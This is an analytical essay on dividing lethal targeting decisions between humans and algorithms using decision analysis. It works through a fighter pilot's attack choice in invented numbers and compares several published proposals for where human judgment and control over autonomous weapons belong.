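# Dividing Lethal Military Decisions Between Humans and Algorithms: The Decision-Analytic Approach

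## A lethal choice written as a decision problem

Decision analysis is a method for making choices whose results are uncertain. It breaks a choice into the available alternatives, the possible outcomes of each alternative, the probability of each outcome, and the value the decision-maker places on it. A short calculation combines the probabilities with the values to rank the alternatives. Analysts have applied the method to bids for offshore oil leases and to the treatment of patients. A decision to attack a military target has the same form, except that its outcomes include deaths, some intended by the attacker and others only foreseen.

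In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021) use decision analysis to divide a lethal choice into steps and ask who should perform each one. They therefore regard the usual question, whether algorithms or humans should make life-and-death choices, as a false dichotomy. All three were then serving US Air Force officers, and two had Harvard doctorates in decision science. They would leave valuing the outcomes to people and most of the other steps to machines. Judging any such division requires knowing what the steps are and how each contributes to the result.

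### Where the method comes from

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli observed that people who buy insurance are not maximising the money they can expect to hold. He suggested that they maximise its expected usefulness to them, which is the usefulness of each outcome weighted by its likelihood. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, trace the modern foundation to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944). The key theorem, in an appendix to the second edition (1947), is that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, each outcome can be given a number, called a utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One of the axioms is transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

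Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table. The statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. A probability then measures how confident the person is that an event will happen. This matters in war because commanders rarely have a long run of identical engagements from which to estimate probabilities.

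Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford did much to turn this theory into a working method. The method had an early military connection. Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis* that he read von Neumann and Morgenstern while he was a research assistant working on submarine detection. He began teaching a course in decision analysis in 1964 and published a textbook in 1968. Howard independently chose the same name and used it in the title of a 1966 paper. According to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), he began thinking about the subject when a participant at a General Electric seminar asked whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste.

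The remaining problem was how to value outcomes that are good in one respect and bad in another, such as a strike that destroys its target and kills a passer-by. Raiffa spent the summer of 1964 at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, reviewing the methods behind its reports. He found that they often neglected competing objectives, and that all too often "the hard drove out the soft". He and his student Ralph Keeney later developed a theory of utility for several objectives at once, which they set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

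Smith and von Winterfeldt describe decision analysis as a mainly prescriptive discipline that aims to help real people choose better, allowing for their sometimes poor judgment. The military proposal by DeWees and colleagues goes beyond this aim. They accept that pilots do not calculate utilities in the cockpit, and they do not think pilots should. Machines can do these calculations, but only if every part of the decision is expressed in numbers.

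### The four parts of the pilot's choice

DeWees and colleagues use the example of a fighter pilot hunting surface-to-air missiles. She begins by identifying her alternatives. She can attack from long range, which is safer for her, or from close range, which is more dangerous but more likely to succeed. The paper lists only these two, but holding fire also belongs on the list, because comparing two attacks can show which is better without showing that either is worth making.

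The article lists four outcomes, in which the pilot destroys the missile and survives, destroys it and dies, misses it and survives, or misses it and dies. In principle, the description of an outcome should include everything about it that matters to the decision, and these four descriptions leave too much out. The deaths of bystanders and enemy combatants are counted as losses in the article's later discussion of values, but neither group is in the list of outcomes.

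Each outcome then needs a probability conditional on the alternative the pilot chooses. For each alternative, these probabilities add up to one. The condition is easy to get wrong. Suppose that pilots in earlier operations flew in close only against weakly defended sites. Most of them would have survived, but the pilot could learn little from their survival rate about her own chances if she flew in close against a strongly defended one.

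The remaining element is the value trade-off, which is how much of one good is worth a given amount of another. The pilot has to place destroying missiles and losing lives on a single scale, so that a gain on one side can offset a loss on the other by a definite amount. DeWees and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a value on life, and they call the trade-off an ethical judgement as well as a military one. The case for dividing the work between machines and people rests on the difference between alternatives, outcomes and probabilities, which concern what can happen, and the trade-off, which concerns what somebody wants to happen.

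### Expected utility

The rule for combining the parts is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. For an alternative *A*,

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P_A(o)* is the probability of outcome *o* if the decision-maker chooses *A*, and *U(o)* is the utility of that outcome. The decision-maker should choose the alternative with the highest total.

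A non-military example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows that utilities must measure how much better one outcome is than another, as well as rank them. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She assigns 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

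Ranking the outcomes from best to worst is therefore not enough, because the calculation also depends on the size of the gaps between their utilities. A commander who says only that losing a pilot is worse than missing a target has not said how much worse. The absolute size of the utilities has no meaning, since multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the ranking of the alternatives.

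### The pilot's choice in numbers

DeWees and colleagues attach no figures to their pilot. The figures below are invented, purely to show how the calculation runs.

The pilot destroys the missile with probability 0.8 from close range, and she and her aircraft survive with probability 0.90. From long range, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.99. If the two events are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, the probability of each combination of outcomes is the product of the individual probabilities. For example, the probability that a close attack destroys the missile and the pilot and aircraft survive is 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72.

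For the values, let the destroyed missile count 100, the loss of the pilot and aircraft −500, and the death of each bystander −100. Leaving bystanders aside for a moment, the four outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | Utility | Probability, close range | Probability, long range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile destroyed, aircraft survives | 100 | 0.72 | 0.495 |
| Missile destroyed, aircraft lost | −400 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
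| Missile not destroyed, aircraft survives | 0 | 0.18 | 0.495 |
| Missile not destroyed, aircraft lost | −500 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

The close attack comes to 72 − 32 + 0 − 10 = 30 and the long-range attack to 49.5 − 2 + 0 − 2.5 = 45, so with these values the pilot should attack from long range.

Bystanders change the answer. Let the expected number of bystander deaths be 0.1 from close range and 0.4 from long range, perhaps because the pilot sees less of what is on the ground from far away. At −100 for each death, this takes 10 points from the close attack and 40 from the other:

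- close range: 30 − 10 = 20
- long range: 45 − 40 = 5
- hold fire: 0

The close attack now ranks first, although it carries ten times the risk to the pilot.

Holding fire scores 0 because, like a harmless miss, it leaves the missile standing, the aircraft safe and the bystanders alive. The 100 points for destroying the missile already reflect the value of preventing any damage it might do later, so holding fire loses no points for that damage.

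The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because a missile battery that survives the attack can go on shooting at the aircraft. The assumption affects the four probabilities in the table but not the totals. The utility of each outcome is the value of the missile plus the value of the aircraft, so the close attack is worth 100 × 0.8 − 500 × 0.1 = 30 however the two events are related. The totals would depend on the assumption if the commander thought it worse to lose a pilot on a failed mission than on a successful one.

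The bystander figures are simplified in a similar way. An expectation of 0.4 deaths could mean a 40 per cent chance of killing one person or a 4 per cent chance of killing ten. Because each death counts as a flat −100, both have the same expected utility. Someone who thinks ten deaths in one strike are more than ten times as bad as one would need a different utility function.

The three values also imply some uncomfortable trade-offs. A bystander's death counts as much as the destruction of a missile, and the loss of the pilot and her aircraft counts as much as the deaths of five bystanders. With no bystanders present, someone who holds these values would accept up to a 20 per cent chance of losing the pilot and aircraft to be certain of destroying the missile, since 0.2 × 500 = 100. The values don't include the missile's crew, so their deaths don't affect the decision.

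### What "rational" means here

A decision analyst would call the close attack the rational choice, meaning only that it agrees with the probabilities and values the decision-maker has stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. A commander who gave bystanders no weight would choose the long-range attack, by 45 to 30, and would be just as rational in this sense. DeWees and colleagues likewise warn that "rational" means neither "ethical" nor "successful".

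The close attack misses the missile one time in five and loses the aircraft one time in ten. Its score of 20 is an average, and no single sortie ends in a result worth 20. Whether the aircraft returns safely would not show whether the decision was right. DeWees takes the same view of leadership in general, arguing in a profile by Ralph Ranalli for the Harvard Kennedy School that leaders should look at how people reach a decision and not only at whether it turned out well.

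DeWees and colleagues justify following the average on the grounds that it gives the best results in the long run. Mathematically, over many independent repetitions of the same gamble, the average result will very probably be close to the expected one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many important choices come only a few times, that successive trials often influence one another, and that a very probable result is still not certain. All three points apply in war. An enemy who has lost one missile battery, for example, will probably move the next. And even if an air force flies enough sorties for its losses to average out, that doesn't help a pilot who dies on the first.

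The other defence rests on the axioms. Anyone whose preferences satisfy them already chooses as if to maximise expected utility. Not everybody accepts the axioms, however. In 1953 Maurice Allais published a set of gambles on which many people, Savage among them, made choices that violated them. Savage reconsidered and changed his preferences to fit the axioms, but others have taken such cases as evidence against the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four main challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that have no common measure, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. The lack of a common measure is probably the most serious of these for a decision to kill. If there is no fact about how many missiles a bystander's life is worth, a commander who writes down −100 is choosing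 that value rather than estimating it.

### The law of war

The calculation so far does not account for the law, and a high expected utility does not make an attack legal. Three legal rules matter most here. The first is distinction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises it as allowing attackers to directly target only combatants, fighters, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives.

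Proportionality deals with civilian harm that the attacker expects but does not aim at. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack when that harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (quoted in Crimes of War's *Art 51*). Attackers must also take precautions, which are feasible steps to spare civilians; The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law cites Articles 57 and 58 of the same treaty. The ICRC explains that incidental harm to civilians can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

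Proportionality, like expected utility, depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on what followed. But the treaty sets no rate of exchange between civilian lives and military advantage, so the long-range attack's score of 5 does not show that 0.4 expected deaths are acceptable. The pilot also has another way to attack, with a quarter of the risk to bystanders but a one-in-ten chance of losing the aircraft. Whether that option counts as feasible under the duty of precaution is a matter of legal judgement. An alternative that fails any of these rules should come off the list, whatever its score.

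### Two kinds of system

Software could carry out this calculation in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. The ICRC defines a decision-support system as a computerised tool whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform a human decision. The system does not act on them itself. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes particular interest in these systems among commanders at the operational level of war, who must absorb a great deal of information quickly. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action.

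If a cockpit display shows the pilot the scores 20, 5 and 0 and she decides whether to attack, the display is a decision-support system. An uncrewed aircraft that computes the same kind of scores, picks the missile battery as its target and fires is an autonomous weapon. Both may use the same formula. DeWees and colleagues consider both, since they would let commanders build their values into the utility function in advance so that a system can act at machine speed when it has to. For the uncrewed aircraft, a person would therefore set the −100 for a bystander's death before the flight, possibly without knowing who would be near the missile.

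## Proposals for who does which step

DeWees and colleagues propose that algorithms list the alternatives, define the possible outcomes and estimate the probabilities, with occasional help from people. Only people would decide how to value the outcomes. Psychologists, engineers, economists and lawyers have proposed other divisions, some of them decades older, and these do not all assign the same steps to people.

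### Machines forecast and commanders value

The case for using machines in the first two steps is that real combat involves far more than two ways to attack and four possible results. A program can explore many combinations and may find options the staff had not considered. DeWees and colleagues would still have people supply some of the assumptions and starting points, because they think human imagination helps there.

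DeWees and colleagues would give people less say over probabilities, which they compare to long division and consider "best left to machines". People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, but the base rate, or how often the event has happened in the past, is a better guide. They are even worse at judging chains of events. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the pilot finds the battery, her weapon guides correctly and the warhead goes off, and each of these has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it. Each stage is likely, but the whole attack succeeds only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). DeWees and colleagues would still let people make marginal corrections to an algorithm when its training data are unrepresentative.

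That comparison gives the machines too much credit, because nobody can check a probability for a battle without close precedent the way anyone can check a long division. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues warn that few military models other than physics-based ones have been adequately validated. DeWees and colleagues themselves admit that computer science is still far from being able to do what they propose.

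They leave values to people for a different reason. Someone who hands the choice to an algorithm, they argue, gives up being a moral actor. They don't claim that people are good at valuing. A commander who knew for certain that a mission would succeed and that the pilot would die could still be torn over whether to order it, and ethical theories disagree about whether and how anyone should make such trade-offs. The proposal therefore assigns three of the steps by competence and valuing by responsibility. Evidence about forecasting could overturn the case for machine probabilities, but even a machine that predicted a commander's values perfectly would not affect the argument about responsibility.

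### Values set in advance

DeWees and colleagues say valuing belongs exclusively to human judgment, yet they would also let commanders set the values in advance, for use at machine speed when necessary. Subordinates, and potentially autonomous machines, could then act while the commander is absent. They consider this a major advantage, and they expect a utility function to convey a leader's wishes better than rules of engagement do, the standing orders on when forces may fire.

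The tension arises because "humans set the values" can mean either that a person writes down the numbers or that a person weighs the case at hand. A commander who has time does both, but when the system acts at machine speed, she has only written down the numbers.

In the paper's hypothetical example of a documented trade-off, a commander tells someone that there is a 12 per cent chance of not surviving the mission and that she judges the target to be worth it. She knows the mission, the person and the probability before she commits herself, whereas a commander who fills in a utility function a week earlier knows none of these.

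A commander's stated values can go out of date before the aircraft attacks, as the pilot's example shows. Suppose the missile is worth *V* points instead of 100. The close attack then scores 0.8*V* − 60, the long-range attack scores 0.5*V* − 45, and holding fire scores 0, so holding fire is best whenever *V* is below 75. If the battery mattered mainly because it threatened an air raid planned for the next day, and headquarters cancels the raid, the missile might now be worth 30. A commander who had heard the news would hold fire, but an uncrewed aircraft following her stated values exactly would still use the figure of 100 and attack.

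One remedy is a more detailed function, in which the missile counts for 100 if a raid is coming and 30 if not. Somebody then has to foresee every circumstance that could change the missile's value. The machine also has to predict which of these circumstances it is in, so the valuing depends partly on its estimates.

DeWees and colleagues answer that responsibility stays with the decision-maker as long as the trade-offs can be traced back to her. They would also have developers let commanders tailor the values, and would require any targeting system to show a clear line of accountability. This may settle who is responsible for the attack on the battery, but that person would have called the attack off. DeWees and colleagues also do not say who decides that machine speed has become necessary, although that decision determines which kind of human control applies.

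### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay draw a similar line using the economics of technology. They break a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and match these to the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) familiar to military readers. Prediction means filling in missing information from the information available, so it covers recognising a vehicle in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgment means specifying the payoffs, or setting the utilities in decision-analytic terms. In war, this includes an operation's objectives and its limits, such as rules of engagement.

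They argue that machine learning has made prediction cheap, and that when a good becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter, cheaper prediction should increase demand for judgment, because each new prediction is useful only if somebody has decided what follows from it.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, set out the economic model behind this argument. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always has the same payoff, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. She does not know the risky action's payoffs at the start and has to work out what it would be worth in each state, which takes effort. Holding fire fits the safe action fairly well, and attacking fits the risky one. In the model, prediction and judgment increase each other's value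 as long as judgment is not too difficult. That condition is a problem for the military application, since Goldfarb and Lindsay say that judgment is hard in general and harder still when lives are at stake.

Unlike DeWees and colleagues, Goldfarb and Lindsay say when judgment can be fixed in advance, which is when someone can define precisely the conditions for each action. One judgment then covers many cases, and power tends to move to the top of the organisation. In complex or unusual situations, people have to judge again with each prediction, which spreads decisions down the ranks. In their medical example, some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, which the developer of a diagnostic system could write in beforehand. Diabetes, depression and hypertension call for different treatment in different patients, so the system should show its prediction to a doctor and let the doctor decide.

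Their conclusion about where to automate depends on two conditions, the supply of data and the difficulty of the judgment:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

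In the risky cell, a machine has clear goals but too little information to pursue them well, so it may fire on civilians or friendly forces. Pre-set values can put a military task in this cell. When a commander assigns −100 to a bystander's death, she turns a difficult judgment into a defined one, at least on paper, but adds no data about who is standing near the missile. If the data were already sparse, the task moves from the cell where people have the advantage to the one where automation is risky.

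The table is harder to apply to a single strike than to a category of work. An air force may have thousands of test results on how often a weapon hits from a given range but almost no data on how many people sleep in the building beside the battery, so the same strike belongs in both columns. Considering each probability separately, as the decision-analytic breakdown allows, seems more sensible.

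Goldfarb and Lindsay also leave no obvious place for listing the alternatives. In *How AI Can Lead to Better Predictions*, Klein (2017) reports that Goldfarb earlier defined judgment more broadly, as everything in a decision except data and prediction. Under that definition, people would list the options, whereas DeWees and colleagues give the job to machines. So do French and Lindsay (Lisa, not Jon), who argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* that generating options is the most ethical and valuable role for AI. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) objects that commanders cannot exercise judgment over options that the software never shows them.

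Another objection is that prediction and judgment will not stay separate. An article from CSIS, a Washington research centre, predicts that the line between machines that analyse data and humans who decide will become increasingly blurred. If software labels a vehicle "hostile" only when it is 90 per cent sure, someone has already decided how bad a mistaken label would be. An officer who sees the label but not the percentage receives a prediction that includes that value judgment.

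### Whether war supplies the conditions

Goldfarb and Lindsay's later work is mostly about whether good data and clear judgment exist in war at all. In *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022), they argue that both may be missing, or present to a lesser degree than in business. They therefore expect wars fought with AI to involve uncertainty, friction within organisations and chronic controversy. They had already argued in 2020 that an intelligent enemy would deliberately make matters worse. If a machine becomes good at solving a problem, the enemy has a reason to change the problem, poison the data or present targets that are more morally controversial.

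Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) comes closest to the method of DeWees and colleagues. He recommends breaking decisions into tasks to find which tasks an organisation can automate. Full automation may be feasible if somebody can specify the decision in advance as "if X then Y" and there is plenty of data for telling X from not-X. Video games meet both conditions. A ride-sharing company meets them for finding routes and sending bills, but when Lindsay wrote, he thought it still needed a driver's judgment in crowded streets.

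Lindsay then goes through eight conditions that Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell proposed in 2017 for tasks suited to machine learning, and finds that war complicates all of them. Tolerance of error looks the easiest to meet, since armed forces accept that some bombs will miss, but they can tolerate less error in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. Another condition is that the relationship the machine has learned should not change quickly. Lindsay points out that if AI speeds up war, it undermines this condition.

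Lindsay revives a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for shooting down ballistic missiles. Parnas argued in 1985 that nobody can write fire-control software without assuming certain characteristics of the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy can change those characteristics on the day of battle. Engineers normally fix such mistakes in the field, as in Vietnam, where they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. But a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

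Parnas was criticising software that followed hand-written rules, and Lindsay accepts that machine learning is less brittle. But his explanation of where automation succeeds applies to both kinds of software. He thinks it succeeds where an organisation has already made the task routine through standards, procedures and shared expectations, which favours logistics, personnel and medicine over combat. He does not rule out lethal automation, and notes that armed forces already connect automated classifiers to automated lethal action to some extent.

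These arguments rest on history and on analogy with business. A RAND study for the US Air Force, *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), is more systematic about what makes a military problem suitable for a given AI system. It lists ten characteristics of command problems, including Goldfarb and Lindsay's two conditions, the availability of data and the clarity of goals. The other eight include the pace of operations, how much chance affects the results of an action, and how quickly the environment changes.

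Walsh and colleagues measure that last characteristic by how long past tactics and learning take to go out of date. In their illustration, planners might expect their knowledge to hold for at least two weeks but probably not for more than a month. Pre-set values and probabilities need a similar expiry date because they can also go out of date, as the missile's value did in the example above when headquarters cancelled the raid. DeWees and colleagues do not provide one.

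### Edwards's division of probability

Ward Edwards, an American psychologist who helped to found the experimental study of decisions, proposed a different division of work in 1962. DeWees and colleagues assign the whole task of estimating a probability to machines, whereas Edwards wanted people to judge how strongly each piece of evidence supported one hypothesis over another and a computer to combine their judgments. He called this arrangement a probabilistic information processing system, or PIP.

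The computer used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For two hypotheses, the rule is

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_n$$

where each *L* is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable that piece of evidence would be if the first hypothesis were true than if the second were. Suppose an analyst thinks an attack and an exercise equally likely at first. She judges that the movement of fuel trucks is three times as probable before an attack as before an exercise, and that a period of radio silence is four times as probable. The computer multiplies 1 × 3 × 4 and reports odds of 12 to 1 in favour of an attack.

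Edwards wanted the computer to combine the evidence because people do it badly. In one experiment, he and his colleagues described two bags of poker chips, one with 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, the other with the proportions reversed. They picked a bag at random and drew 12 chips from it, putting each one back before the next draw, and got 8 red and 4 blue. Most people put the probability that it was the mostly red bag at between 0.7 and 0.8. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip by 3/7, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and the correct probability is 0.97. Edwards called this tendency to revise opinions too little "conservatism".

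In 1968, Edwards, Lawrence Phillips, William Hays and Barbara Goodman ran the main test, a large simulation of strategic warning set in the 1970s. They compared the PIP with three systems in which operators combined the evidence in their heads. When the PIP gave odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a hypothesis, the next best system gave only 4.5 to 1 on the same evidence.

The computer drew much stronger conclusions from the same reports, but they were not necessarily closer to the truth, and an overconfident system is dangerous in a warning centre. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. If two reports each have a likelihood ratio of 10 but the second repeats the first, the correct factor is 10, and a computer that treats them as independent will use 100.

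In Edwards's design, the computer's probabilities could either inform a human decision or be combined with a table of payoffs to select the action with the highest expected value. Edwards therefore anticipated both decision-support systems and machines that act on pre-set values. His scheme is more useful than a machine forecast when there are few past cases to learn from, because people can judge the strength of evidence about events that have never happened, but the quality of the result then depends on those judgments.

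### Stages and levels of automation

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines, rejected all-or-nothing assignments in a 2000 paper. They distinguished four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the action out. For decisions they used a ten-level scale that Sheridan had developed with William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a complete set of alternatives at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself, and the levels differ only in what it tells people, until at level 10 it ignores them.

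The scale includes distinctions that DeWees and colleagues leave out. A cockpit display with the scores 20, 5 and 0 is at about level 4. An aircraft that will launch its weapon in ten seconds unless the pilot objects is at level 6, and an uncrewed aircraft acting on pre-set values is at level 7 or above. All three could have the same human-written utility function, so knowing who supplies the values would not distinguish them. The scale also counts listing the alternatives as part of the decision. A machine that gives a short list instead of a complete one is at level 3 rather than level 2.

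Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would first choose the level of automation by its effects on the people involved, such as changes in workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. They would then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. They were willing to highly automate the gathering and analysis of information if the system was reliable, but advised lower levels of automation for selecting decisions when the risks were high.

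In one air-defence experiment they drew on, Charles Crocoll and Bruce Coury (1990) gave participants an imperfect aid for identifying aircraft. Some participants received the aid's assessment of an aircraft, while others received a recommendation about what to do. The aid's errors hurt performance more among those who received recommendations. This is a reason to show commanders probabilities and let them decide what to do, even if a computer could do the final calculation. However, this is only one laboratory study, and its aid was much simpler than a modern targeting system.

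This scheme includes values in the decision selection stage, together with the options and the choice between them, so values do not have a separate stage. A designer could therefore follow the recommended level of automation without making clear whose values the machine uses to rank its suggestions.

### A legal division

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers then at the US Naval War College, divided the decision according to the rule of proportionality. Their article *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) argues that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. They thought a machine could estimate the civilian harm expected from an attack. US forces already had a procedure for producing this forecast, called a collateral damage estimate, from factors such as the weapon's effects and the likely presence of civilians, and software could follow much the same procedure.

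They were more doubtful about military advantage, which they thought machines were unlikely to assess well soon because it depends on a context that keeps changing. The missile battery, for example, was worth attacking the day before the planned raid but not after headquarters cancelled the raid. They did think operators could program a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target, set it conservatively and adjust it as the situation changed.

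Unlike a utility, a ceiling of this kind rules out any attack that exceeds it, however large the military advantage. With the pilot's numbers, a ceiling of 0.2 expected bystander deaths rules out the long-range attack, at 0.4, and permits the close attack, at 0.1. In the expected-utility calculation, a large enough advantage can outweigh the expected deaths. If the missile were worth 1,000 points, the long-range attack would score 455. A ceiling therefore protects bystanders more firmly when the machine overestimates the target's value. But harm below the ceiling may still be unacceptable if the target is worth little, so to satisfy the law, somebody still has to judge whether the ceiling suits the advantage expected from the particular attack.

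Schmitt and Thurnher's line also divides what DeWees and colleagues call values. A commander's view of how bad it is to kill a bystander (the −100) may stay the same for a whole campaign, while the worth of a target such as the missile (the 100) can change within an hour.

### Fixing the balance at design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues for advance control in its purest form. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, but little else is known. Any white van that soldiers or drones see may be harmless or may carry fighters or explosives. The operators have to judge it by its movements, the timing, its distance from known threats and how far its behaviour departs from local habits.

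Santoro disputes the usual view that such judgments belong to people on the spot. He argues that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle put them into a model, and that if they aren't, the person is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue. He also responds to the objection that every battle is new. If a situation is too novel for a model with extensive operational data behind it, he sees no reason to expect one tired operator to do better.

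Any system, human or algorithmic, will sometimes miss a real threat and sometimes attack a harmless van, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. Santoro wants the balance between these errors to be set beforehand through doctrine, rules of engagement, and legal and political accountability. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, rather than serve as the last check on individual attacks.

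In decision-analytic terms, the balance between the errors is a value trade-off. Let stopping a real threat be worth *B* and attacking a harmless van cost *C*, with holding fire at zero. If *p* is the probability that the van is hostile, attacking is better when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If *B* is 100 and *C* is 400, the system should attack only when its confidence is above 80 per cent. The main attraction of Santoro's proposal is that a headquarters could fix those two numbers in advance, so that every unit would use the same standard.

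However, he does not separate this trade-off from the detector's error rates. A hypothetical detector might flag 90 per cent of hostile vans and 5 per cent of harmless ones. In a district where one white van in ten is hostile, 1,000 vans will produce 90 correct flags and 45 false ones, so a third of the flagged vans are harmless. Where one in a hundred is hostile, the same number of vans will produce about 9 correct flags and 50 false ones, so roughly 85 per cent of the flagged vans are harmless. The detector's error rates are the same in both districts. Neither flag meets the 80 per cent standard by itself, and the second falls far short. Designers can decide how bad each error is, but somebody still has to estimate what share of vans in the district are hostile that week.

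Santoro's argument against the override applies only to an operator under extreme time pressure who has no more information than the system. An operator who has just heard over the radio that a family is leaving the area in a white van has a good reason to stop that one attack. Monitoring for drift would not help the family, because drift becomes visible only after several engagements, and may never become visible if nobody learns who was in the vans.

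The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* agrees with Santoro about building limits in, arguing that legal and ethical constraints work better inside a model's objectives and escalation thresholds than in occasional outside reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, starts from much the same facts as Santoro but reaches the opposite conclusion. It accepts that autonomy is most useful when decisions are fast and communications fail. But AI models are also most fragile under those conditions, and operators are most inclined to trust them, so the paper calls on Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements. The disagreement depends on how often human operators catch a system's errors or add their own, and neither side offers measurements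 of either.

They also differ about blame. Santoro would extend military law's distinctions between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to the engineers who design a system and the officials who buy it. DeWees and colleagues want responsibility to be traceable to one decision-maker. Goldfarb and Lindsay fear that when many people contribute judgments, responsibility is spread so widely that no one is accountable.

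### The schemes compared

The schemes would handle the cancelled raid differently. DeWees and colleagues would let the uncrewed aircraft attack on its old values if machine speed was necessary, and Santoro's operators would not be there to stop an individual attack. Under Schmitt and Thurnher's scheme, the aircraft would attack unless somebody had lowered the ceiling. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would probably want a person to choose, given the stakes. Goldfarb and Lindsay would want fresh judgment whenever the target's value could not be specified beforehand.

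| Scheme | Alternatives and outcomes | Probabilities | Values | The individual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeWees and colleagues | Machine, with some human input | Machine, with marginal human corrections | People, if necessary in advance | A person, or a machine using pre-set values |
| Goldfarb and Lindsay | No separate place | Machine, if data are plentiful | People | A machine only if data are plentiful and judgment is defined |
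| Edwards | No separate place for alternatives | People judge the evidence, a computer combines it | People, through a table of payoffs | A person or a computer |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Part of selecting the decision | Machine to a high degree, if reliable | No separate place | Lower automation when risks are high |
| Schmitt and Thurnher | Not addressed | Machine can estimate civilian harm | People judge military advantage and set ceilings | A machine, within adjustable ceilings |
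| Santoro | Not addressed | Machine | People, at design | A machine, with operators watching for systemic failure |
| **Main conflict** | Whether a machine may decide which options people see | Whether people should judge the evidence | Whether values set in advance are enough | Whether a person must be able to stop it |

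## Listing the alternatives and outcomes

DeWees and colleagues would have machines identify alternatives, outcomes and probabilities because they consider this work "complicated but unobjectionable". But listing alternatives and outcomes is open to objection, because a commander can't choose an option or weigh a harm that isn't on the list. Whoever draws up the list can therefore settle the decision before the commander has assigned a value to any outcome.

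### What the list has to contain

The pilot's two attacks differ only in range. A fuller list would include alternatives that differ in kind, such as jamming the battery's radar, routing friendly aircraft around the battery, sending a drone for another look, waiting, or holding fire altogether. Waiting belongs on the list because it has its own risks and benefits, but it is easy to forget because it seems to put the decision off.

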